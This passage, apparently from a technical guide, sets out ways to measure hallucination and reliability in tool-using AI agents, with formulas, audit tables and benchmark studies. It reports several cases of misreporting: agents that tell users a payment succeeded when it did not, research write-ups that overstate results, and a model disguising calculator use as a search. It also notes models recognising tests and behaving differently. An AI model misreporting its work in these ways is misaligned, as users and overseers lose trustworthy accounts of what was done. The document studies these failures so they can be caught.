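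This is encouraging for agents built on reasoning models, but self-conditioning is different from propagation. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total got credit for that turn. Steps 5 to 8 of the invoice run would all get credit too, since each is correct given the false account number. A reasoning model may avoid making new mistakes after an old one and still send money to the wrong account.

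Wang and colleagues cite evidence from more realistic tasks. When GPT-4 ran in SWE-agent, a coding agent, its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files may explain some of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the next. Wang and colleagues also cite a comparison that held the model and task fixed. After an agent made a tool call outside the usual sequence, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. However, an unusual call isn't necessarily a hallucination.

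Because of self-conditioning, an evaluator should calculate h only from the steps up to and including each run's first hallucination. Later steps don't affect the chance of a clean run, and including them makes h too high. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of hallucinating at each step until its first hallucination, and a 10% chance at each step afterwards. Over 50 steps, 61% of runs are clean. But dividing all hallucinations by all steps gives a rate of 2.9%, and the basic formula then predicts that only 23% are clean.

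### Whether the risk falls during a run

The basic formula also assumes that h stays constant. The main evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and an agent's 50% horizon as the length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

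Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that agents have a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. If it is constant, success falls by half with each additional stretch of the same length, as radioactive material decays by half with each half-life. With T50 for the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

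S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

Ord applied the basic formula with minutes of human work in place of steps, arguing that a long task may be a series of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data.

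People seemed to follow a different curve. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine results from people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard for agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This adds a shape parameter, k:

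S(t) = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

When k = 1, the hazard is constant. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, and Ord puts them at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The two versions give quite different predictions away from the 50% horizon:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
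|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 times the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Success at 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | about 1/1,160 |
| 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

A falling hazard therefore improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for anyone who needs high reliability. Even the last row understates the uncertainty. METR's own log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because very few of the tasks are in the range where the two differ most.

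These data include task failures from every cause, such as poor planning, missing skills and running out of time. An agent's hallucination rate could rise during a run while its overall hazard fell, so an evaluator should not use k = 0.6 to predict hallucinations.

### Differences between tasks

The hazard may not fall within individual tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same falling curve.

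Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk of hallucination, while the other half carry a 4% risk at every step. The average risk at the first step is 2%. By the end of step 50, most of the risky runs have had a hallucination, and only about 12% of the runs that are still clean (free of hallucinations) are risky ones. The average risk per step among clean runs has therefore fallen to about 0.5%, even though no task became safer. About 56% of all runs are clean after 50 steps, compared with the 36% that the basic formula predicts from a constant 2% risk.

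Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard falls within tasks, the chance that both runs succeed should be lower than that. Zhao finds no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. The results instead suggest a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older release and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. That finding is fragile, because when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, it held for three of the five models in the older release and none of the ten strongest in the newer one.

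The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 chains of each length eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed.

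Three further experiments confirmed the effect, including one on gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. The experiments used arithmetic without tools, so the effect may differ in size for agents. They are still a good reason to measure h on runs as long as those the company expects.

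*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a task about four times as long were equivalent to four short tasks in a row, the model should complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer tasks, but it completed only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* takes such results as evidence that errors are correlated across steps and that reliability falls faster than the basic formula predicts.

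But while the basic formula was too optimistic for that one model, it was probably too pessimistic for the ten models as a group. On average, they completed 76.3% of short tasks. From that, the formula gives a completion rate of about 34% for long tasks, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between the models. The actual average was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on the longest ones.

Runs on longer tasks also failed sooner. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Earlier errors can't explain much of this, since the agent had barely begun. More likely, the long tasks were harder from the start, or a longer assignment made the same early work harder, as in Zhao's experiment.

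### When compounding is only one explanation

When an agent does worse than a simpler system, compounding errors may not be the cause. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of using a language model to answer questions about source code, such as how a user's input reaches a database. In the first, the model wrote a query for an analysis tool. In the second, it filled in a structured form, which ordinary software turned into a query. In the third, it worked as an agent, calling tools in a loop until it had an answer.

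With Qwen 2.5 72B, the structured form gave the right result in 58.3% of trials, direct queries in 43.3%, and the agent in 25.0%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that even an agent with 90% accuracy per step would succeed about 59% of the time over that many steps. Narasimhan says the agent's poor results are consistent with compounding errors, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

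The 90% accuracy per step is assumed, and the 59% success rate it implies is far above the agent's actual 25%. Compounding alone would give 25% only if accuracy per step were about 75%. Some per-step accuracy will always match a single success rate, so the match is not evidence that compounding explains the agent's result.

Other causes are also likely. The agent reached the ten-step limit without answering in 8 of its 60 trials. It also had to write its answer as text, which made it harder to match with the correct output, and a more lenient comparison raised its score from 25% to 35%. The two smaller models took fewer steps than Qwen 2.5 72B but scored only 15%. A proper test would measure accuracy per step separately, then check whether it predicts success on tasks of different lengths.

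### Whether errors can grow out of control

So far, we have treated each run as either clean or not. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, instead add up how far the agent's responses depart from the facts across a series of tool calls. They score each response's distortion from 0 to 1, based on missing or incorrect facts and on differences in meaning from the correct answer. The total after T calls is D(T).

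Their proof uses a martingale, a sequence in which the best prediction of the next value is always the current one. Here the sequence is the best forecast of the final total, updated after each call. If no single response can change that forecast by more than a fixed amount c, a standard result called Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can stray from its expected value. The probability that D(T) exceeds its expected value by more than the following amount is at most η:

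c × √(2T × ln(1/η))

The expected total distortion grows at most in proportion to the number of calls, T, while the likely deviation from it grows only with the square root of T. Four times as many calls could mean four times the distortion but only twice the deviation. Fan, Tan and colleagues conclude that this rules out exponential growth in errors.

The first half of that result is true by definition, because each score is at most 1 and so the total can't exceed T. The result is also consistent with the basic formula. With h = 2%, the expected number of hallucinations rises linearly, from 0.4 in 20 steps to 1 in 50, while the share of runs without any hallucinations falls exponentially. An evaluator who cares about even a single wrong payment needs to know the share of runs without hallucinations.

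The limit on deviations depends on strong assumptions. The influence of each response must shrink by a constant factor, β, with each later call, and a response must not affect too many later calls at once. The invoice run breaks the first condition because the invented account number matters as much at step 6, when the agent sends the money, as it did at step 3.

The guarantee is also weak for runs of ordinary length. In a simple chain, the limit c equals 1 + α/(1 − β), where α measures how strongly one response can affect later ones. With β = 0.7, the value in the main experiment, and α at its maximum of 1, c is 4.3. If distortion averages 0.5 per call, it takes about 450 calls for the 95% bound to fall below the largest possible total. Even if responses had no lasting influence, it would take about 24 calls.

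In the experiments, total distortion grew steadily. After 10 calls, it averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, or about 0.5 per call. But these are small, old models, the tools returned fixed answers from a cache, and the 60-call chains were run only six times per setting. A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean that half the facts were wrong, since a correct answer in different words still receives some distortion score.

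Fan, Tan and colleagues recommend checking the agent against reliable sources about every nine steps, which is how long it takes influence to fall below 5% when β = 0.7. If the agent acts on its results, it is better to check just before any action that is hard to undo, such as step 6 of the invoice run.

### What an evaluator has to measure

An evaluator needs to measure four quantities in the agent's own runs: the hallucination rate per step, how that rate changes along the run, how often hallucinations carry over into later steps, and how often the agent recovers. No formula can replace these measurements. For example, an evaluator could start by auditing 200 runs of 40 steps each and recording where the first hallucination occurs.

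| Steps | Runs still clean at the start | First hallucinations | Rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 11–20 | 180 | 18 | 1.0% |
| 21–30 | 162 | 24 | 1.6% |
| 31–40 | 138 | 28 | 2.2% |

Each rate uses only runs that are still clean, because self-conditioning can inflate an average taken over all runs. A run that finishes early should leave the count at that point. Here, 110 of the 200 runs (55%) are clean at the end. Extrapolating from the first 10 steps alone would have given 0.9⁴, or 66%.

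The rising rate could mean that the agent gets less reliable, or that the later steps are harder. To tell these apart, the evaluator can start some runs at step 21 with a correct record of the work so far. If the rate drops back to 1%, the length or content of the earlier trace probably caused the increase. If it stays high, the later steps are probably harder.

It also helps to count the situations likely to cause hallucination. Suppose 1.2% of eight-step invoice runs contain a fabrication, always because the run's one bank lookup returned an empty field. A 40-step task that also has only one bank lookup would have the same 1.2% risk from that source. Spreading the risk evenly over the eight steps and extrapolating to 40 would overstate it at about 6%.

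To measure propagation, the evaluator traces each of the 90 first hallucinations through the steps that follow it. Later steps might have relied on 54 of them (60%), affecting 162 steps in total, an average of three per hallucination. The other 36 may be false remarks that the agent never used.

To measure recovery, the evaluator counts how many of the 90 errors the agent corrected and notes when it corrected them. If it corrected 27, the recovery rate is 30%. But if 9 of those corrections came after an action the agent couldn't undo, the value of r in the formula should be 18/90, or 20%.

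## Choosing the tasks and preparing the test environment

An audit of 200 runs gives misleading rates if the tasks are unlike the agent's real work, or if the test tools don't do what they report. Before scoring any runs, the evaluator should list which fabrications would cause harm, choose the tasks, decide what to record, and test the tools.

### Grading what could do harm

Some fabrications are harmless, but an agent that makes up an account number can send $2,360 to a stranger. The evaluator should list each claim and action in the agent's job that would do harm if it had no basis. For each one, the evaluator should ask whether the company can undo the harm, who relies on the claim or action, and whether anyone checks it before it takes effect.

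Published severity scales help with the first two questions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sorts tools into four classes, from read-only access to internal data to irreversible writes such as wire transfers. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates technical reversibility (whether someone can restore the data) from practical reversibility (whether someone can undo the consequences). For example, the invoice company could delete a false payee in seconds without recovering the money it had sent.

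Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades the actions of agents under attack on seven levels. An action ranks higher if nobody can reverse it, higher again if it affects another party, and higher still if it gives someone new access. A table lists the properties of 24 office tools, so a program can grade a run from its tool calls. The 14 read-only tools always get the lowest level. This works for attacks, but in the invoice run the loss begins with a read-only lookup at step 3. For hallucinations, a claim should get the grade of the worst outcome of acting on it.

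In the table below, grade 3 means that nobody checks the agent's work before it is used and the company can't reliably undo the harm from an error. Grade 2 means that someone relies on the work before it is checked, but the company can correct the harm. Grade 1 means that someone checks the work before anyone relies on it.

| Claim or action | Can the company undo the harm? | Who relies on it? | Who checks first? | Grade |
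|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account number (steps 3, 5 and 6) | Not reliably, once it has paid | The company and the supplier | Nobody (the tool checks only the format) | 3 |
| Invoice matches the order (step 2) | Usually, through a refund | The company | Nobody | 2 |
| No earlier payment (step 4) | Usually, through a refund | The company | Nobody | 2 |
| Invoice marked as paid (step 7) | Yes | Accounts staff, who stop working on it | Nobody until the monthly reconciliation | 2 |
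| Supplier has its money (step 8) | Yes, with a correction | The user | Nobody until the supplier complains | 2 |
| Reason for a delay, in a draft email | Yes | The supplier | The employee who sends it | 1 |

These grades depend on the company's workflow as much as on the agent. If an employee phoned each new payee to confirm the account number, the first row would drop to grade 1. A manager who sees only "Norfield Paper, $2,360, account 40718826" before clicking "approve" can't tell that the number is invented, so that approval shouldn't count as a check.

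Reporting a separate rate for each grade is better than combining the rates into one score. *Recursive Governance* gives an irreversible write ten times the weight of an internal lookup, but ten invented remarks don't do the same harm as one lost payment. The evaluator should also note the amount at stake, since a $500 transfer and a $500,000 transfer would both get grade 3.

### Choosing tasks

Tasks can come from real use, from experts who write them, or from cases that have caused trouble. Only a representative sample of real use can give a base rate, which is how often the agent hallucinates in ordinary work.

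Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well such samples predict behaviour. They took random ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They then compared how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies with how often they appeared after the model's release. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 12 times, compared with 7 times for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble. Those 13 cases concerned disallowed content, such as sexual material, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

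The sizes of the predicted rates were less reliable. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but one was 21 times too low. That prediction was for how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which is close to a false report. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A representative sample is therefore of limited use if the test tools behave differently from the real ones.

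Replaying an agent's tasks is harder because its tools can do real damage. For about 120,000 internal coding runs, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. When another model was shown a real run and an imitation and asked to pick the real one, it at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the imitating model could use the original run, the code files, past tool replies and read-only network access. An invoice agent needs a simpler setup. The company can copy its ledger and supplier database and connect them to a dummy payment service, which avoids the risk of a model inventing tool results.

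Sampling real work also misses rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A company with a few hundred test runs will miss failures that are much more common than that.

Experts can write tasks for rare or new situations, such as a change of bank, and they know the right answer in advance. But they decide how many tasks have a missing account number, so the overall failure rate partly reflects their choices. Models may also recognize artificial tasks as tests and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

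Test cases chosen because they caused trouble show whether a new version handles known problems better, but not how often those problems occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. In 2025, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, when the model reasoned first and could browse the web. On HalluHard's difficult questions, the newer GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 38.2% with search. The two tests also score claims differently, so the choice of questions explains only part of the gap.

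An evaluator can combine the two approaches by sampling extra difficult cases and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose 2% of the company's invoices come from suppliers with missing bank details. A random sample of 500 would include only about 10 of these invoices, so the evaluator takes 250 of them and 250 others.

| Bank details | Share of real invoices | Runs | Runs with a fabrication | Rate |
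|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 98% | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Missing | 2% | 250 | 50 | 20% |

The raw rate is 52/500, or 10.4%. The base rate is (0.98 × 0.8%) + (0.02 × 20%), or about 1.2%. This correction works only if the company knows how common each group is and samples randomly within each one. A collection of past failures allows no such correction, because nobody has sampled the cases that went well. (The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failure is and how precise the estimate has to be.)

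The evaluator should sample whole tasks rather than single steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls, notes that sampling by call over-represents agents that make many calls. If 900 runs have 8 steps each and 100 have 80, the long runs are 10% of the tasks but supply 53% of the steps. The evaluator should also add high-grade cases deliberately, because a random sample may contain too few. In the same study, a model classified only 0.8% of the calls as apparently irreversible, so 1,000 random calls would include about eight.

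### What to record

Scorers can judge a run only from its records, and they usually can't recreate a missing record later because the agent may act differently the next time.

| Record | What scorers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| All prompts, including system instructions and tool descriptions | Whether the task supplied a detail that appears in no observation |
| Versions and settings of the model, harness and tools | Whether a change in the rate came from the model or from the software around it, which can itself cause fabrications |
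| Arguments the model wrote | Whether the model or the harness introduced a wrong value |
| Arguments the tool executed | What the agent's call actually did |
| Raw observations, and the text that reached the model | Whether the model ever saw the evidence |
| State of the data before and after the run | Whether an action took effect |
| Final report | Whether the agent told the user something false |

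The arguments the model writes can differ from those the harness executes. For example, the agent may correctly copy the account number 00718826, but the harness converts it to a number and sends 718826, so the payment fails. If the log holds only the executed call, scorers will find a value that appears in no observation and blame the agent for fabricating it. If the log holds only what the model wrote, they will see a correct call and be unable to explain the failed payment.

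Evaluators need to save two copies of each observation, the full result and the text that reached the model, because some harnesses shorten long results. For the agent that totalled half of a company's revenue, the label depended on whether the output was visibly cut off, which only the second copy can show.

Recording the environment's state matters because an agent can describe an action without taking it. In *Veritas*, a study of automatically written scoring programs, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took a successful banking run and removed the call that logged the customer's identity check. One program still passed the run because the conversation included the customer's date of birth. Another checked the database for a new entry and correctly failed the run.

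Checking the state isn't enough by itself, though. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, but the benchmark marked the task as passed because its expected result was an unchanged database. Experts with the full trace caught the mistake. Across four benchmarks, they disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts and took about 10.8 minutes to review each task. At that pace, checking the outcomes of 200 runs would take about 36 hours, not including any audit of individual steps.

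### Testing the tools

Even complete records will mislead scorers if a test tool reports an action it didn't perform. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 tools from four agent benchmarks for this problem. They reported their findings to three of the benchmarks' teams in September 2026.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each tool's description as a contract and turned its terms into conditions that a program could check. For example, a telecom tool that adds mobile data is supposed to work only on active lines. The program called the tool on a suspended line and compared the environment's state before and after. The tool added 40 GB and billed the customer $80, because someone had disabled the check in its code. They confirmed each defect by reading the code, then traced which task scores depended on the affected data. For one benchmark,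 MedAgentBench, they checked the conditions only by reading the code.

They found seven tool defects and one grader flaw. Each benchmark had at least one tool whose behavior contradicted the information it gave the agent. The clearest case was MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. Whenever an agent submits a change to a record, the environment replies that it "executed successfully", but the record never changes. The benchmark's paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent doesn't see that description. The grader also accepts the reply as evidence. The published success rates on these tasks, which reach 71%, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request, not whether any record changed.

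The telecom tool belongs to τ²-bench. To test whether its defect could affect scores, Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 runs that add data to a suspended line. All of them passed with the faulty tool and failed with a repaired one, so the defect can make a run pass that should fail. However, none of the five reference solutions they replayed for this tool triggered the defect, and the results don't show that any published score is wrong.

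The audit can't show how common such defects are across benchmarks, because two of its four benchmarks were included for their known defects. The best figure is for AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data did not match their descriptions. The checking program missed most of the defects the researchers planted, and manual reading had already found seven of the eight original problems. An evaluator should therefore read the code of the most important tools as well as run automatic checks.

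A faulty tool can make an agent look as if it hallucinated when it didn't. One AgentDojo tool ignores a request to stop a scheduled payment from recurring, but still confirms the update. An agent that passes on this confirmation reports its evidence correctly, yet its report contradicts the bank record.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the invoice company's test version of "mark as paid" returns "Entry saved" without changing the ledger, and three agents use it.

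| Agent | Final report | Scored against the ledger | Scored by the tool's message | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't look at the ledger again | "Marked as paid" | Hallucination | Pass | Supported by its evidence |
| B looks again and sees "unpaid" | "The ledger still shows it as unpaid" | Honest failure | Fail | Supported by its evidence |
| C looks again and sees "unpaid" | "Marked as paid" | Hallucination | Pass | Hallucination |

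An evaluator who uses the ledger comparison will wrongly blame A. Scoring by the tool's message instead rewards C's false report and penalizes B's honest one. The evaluator should repair the tool unless the false confirmation is a deliberate part of the test. In that case, the scoring rules must allow for it.

### Checks to run before scoring

Tasks and scoring rules can be faulty even when the tools work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of those tasks were impossible, so the correct final state was an unchanged database. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the scoring of 146 τ²-bench tasks on runs known to be right or wrong. The scoring classified every run correctly on only 89 tasks. On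 another 33, it caught an average of 53% of the runs with a missing step or a slightly wrong value.

An agent that does nothing can also pass a test built on an invoice with missing bank details, if the test only checks that no payment was made. The test should require the agent to look up the details and tell the user what is missing.

The following checks draw on both studies and on the contract audit:

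1. Call every tool that changes data, once with a valid request and once with a request it should refuse. Compare its message with the state before and after.
2. Run a known correct solution. It must pass, and so must a harmless variation, such as one with an extra lookup.
3. Run an agent that does nothing. It must fail.
4. Run the correct solution with one digit of the account number changed, then with the ledger entry left out. Both must fail.
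5. Make sure that the agent can't read the expected answers.
6. Reset the environment and compare it with the original. Data left over from one run could serve as false evidence in the next.
7. Score the same records three times. The verdicts must not change.
8. Give one run's records to someone who didn't watch it, and ask them to trace every value in the payment to its source.

Automated tools can help find faulty tasks but can't replace human review. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 14 of 34 benchmark tasks. Reviewers checked all 34, confirmed that 12 of the flagged tasks were defective, and found defects the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer. The evaluator should repair or remove faulty tasks before seeing any agent's results, so that the results can't influence which tasks stay in.

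## Testing whole tasks from start to finish

Once the tools and records are sound, the evaluator can run the agent on complete tasks. For each run, the evaluator should judge separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it accurately reported to the user what it did.

### Comparing the final state with the required one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores each run by its outcome, whatever steps the agent took. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle, and the agent talks to the customer and calls tools. At the end, a program compares the database with the single state that the task's writers defined as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the amounts "54.04" and "41.64". A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

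For the invoice run, the required state is one new payment of $2,360 to Norfield's real account, invoice 2291 marked as paid, and no other payments or payees. Without the last condition, an agent that paid Norfield twice would pass. If the bank details are missing, the required state is no payment and no new payee, plus a message telling the user what is missing.

Searching messages for text is the weaker of the two checks. The message "I could not confirm the refund of 54.04" contains the right string but doesn't give the customer an answer. In a study discussed under planted errors, a model scored 63.4% by string matching but only 5.6% by a validator, a fixed program that scores a run from its records.

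An agent can reach the right final state without behaving properly. Yao and colleagues point out that it could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass the test.

### Checking the report against the record

To score the final report, the evaluator lists its factual claims and compares each one with the tool log and the final state. In the original invoice run, the log contains a payment to the account the agent named, but the account isn't Norfield's, so the report is false.

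The two verdicts give four combinations:

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | Pays Norfield and says so | Pays Norfield but says the payment failed, or adds that it emailed a receipt when it didn't |
| Task not done | Says the bank details are missing and it has paid nothing | Pays a stranger and says Norfield has its money |

A false report of success is the most dangerous outcome because nobody has a reason to check the payment until Norfield complains, and by then the stranger may have emptied the account. If the agent correctly reports a failure, an employee can get the bank details and pay the invoice a day late. A false report of failure could lead to a second payment, though the employee has a reason to check the ledger first.

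A success rate can favour the more dangerous agent. Suppose two agents each handle 200 invoices:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Done, true report | 170 | 160 |
| Done, false report | 6 | 4 |
| Not done, true report | 14 | 34 |
| Not done, reported as done | 10 | 2 |
| Success rate | 88% | 82% |
| Share of failures reported as successes | 10 of 24 (42%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

If the company follows up only on failures that the agent admits, it will miss ten failures with A and two with B. The evaluator should therefore publish all four counts.

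A program can check much of the report if the harness makes the agent end with a short form giving the amount, account and payment reference. The evaluator should still score the free-text message, since an agent could fill in the form correctly but overstate its success to the user.

False reports are a particular problem on long tasks, where checking the result may take nearly as much effort as producing it. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training technique for language models that worked as well as a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

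Epoch AI could measure the gain directly, so the write-ups did not affect the score. A manager who read only the write-up would have had a much better impression of the result. The study used a single human method as its target, so it can't show how often agents overstate research results. An overstatement may also come from a generous reading of real data rather than invented data, and an evaluator would need the trace to tell which.

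### Running each task several times

An agent that pays an invoice correctly today may fail on the same invoice tomorrow. To measure this inconsistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where someone can test several answers and keep one that works, but not payments, where a correct second attempt won't recover money the first sent to the wrong recipient.

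If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, and the runs are independent and equally difficult, then:

pass^8 = 0.9^8 = 43%

The evaluator doesn't have to assume equal difficulty. If a task has n runs, of which c succeed, an unbiased estimate of its pass^k is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with 9 successes in 10 runs gets an estimate of C(9, 8) / C(10, 8) = 9/45, or 20%, while one with 10 successes gets 100%. A single failed run can change a task's estimate this much, so only the average over many tasks is useful.

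Differences in difficulty between tasks have a large effect on pass^8 in practice. On τ-bench's retail tasks, gpt-4o succeeded on about 61% of runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was nearly 25%, because the model could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

That also means pass^k is not the chance of completing a batch of different tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the other 10%. Its pass^8 is 90%, since repeating an invoice never changes the result. But if the company picks eight invoices at random, the chance that all eight go right is 43%. To estimate how many invoices will go wrong in a month, an evaluator should use the average success rate. The evaluator can use pass^k to find out whether failures are predictable. If the same 10% of invoices always fail, the company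 can send those to a person.

Newer models still have this problem. *E-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can make exact changes to the data in software products. Kimi-K3, the best of the 11 models, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks but succeeded every time on only 58.8%, so its results varied between attempts on 28.8% of tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates consistency from ability by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. For Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench*, dividing 58.8% by its average of 73.8% gives 0.80, so a fifth of its successes came on tasks that it also failed at least once.

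Repeated runs also help catch false reports. If an agent falsely reports success in 5% of its runs on an invoice task, the chance of seeing at least one false report in eight independent runs is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, compared with 5% in a single run.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

The most thorough evidence on consistency comes from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs different companies' models in a shared harness. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

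Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. From these tests they calculated scores between 0 and 1 for consistency, robustness and predictability, and averaged the three into an overall reliability score. They left safety out of the average because a good overall score could hide a rare disaster.

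Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The table's figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* for τ-bench, and *Benchmark: GAIA* for GAIA.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency of outcomes | Overall reliability |
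|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Least accurate agent on GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Most accurate agent on GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing regularly. For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is 0% or 100%. The least accurate agent on GAIA fails so regularly that it ties with the most accurate one on consistency. An agent that invented an account number every time would get a perfect score. For hallucination risk, pass^k is the better measure because only repeated success raises it.

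Reliability is also hard to compare with accuracy because even the worst agent on GAIA has a reliability of 0.69, so the score has much less room to rise than accuracy does. The results are good evidence that a more accurate agent isn't automatically more consistent, but we can't use them to measure how far reliability has fallen behind accuracy. The margins of error are also wide on τ-bench, which has only 26 tasks.

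Three of the more detailed findings matter for hallucination:

- An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for checking its report. On τ-bench, every agent was overconfident, and for most of them confidence was no guide to which runs had succeeded. GPT-5.2 gave a successful run higher confidence than a failed one about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- Most models scored near the maximum for coping with tool faults, but the test rarely involved missing data. Nine in ten of the injected faults were open failures, such as time-outs and server errors. The published pseudocode also retries a faulty call up to three times, which clears about 90% of the faults before the agent gets a result. By that calculation, only about 0.2% of calls returned partial, malformed or empty data, which Kaynar and colleagues found much more likely to cause fabrication than an outright refusal.
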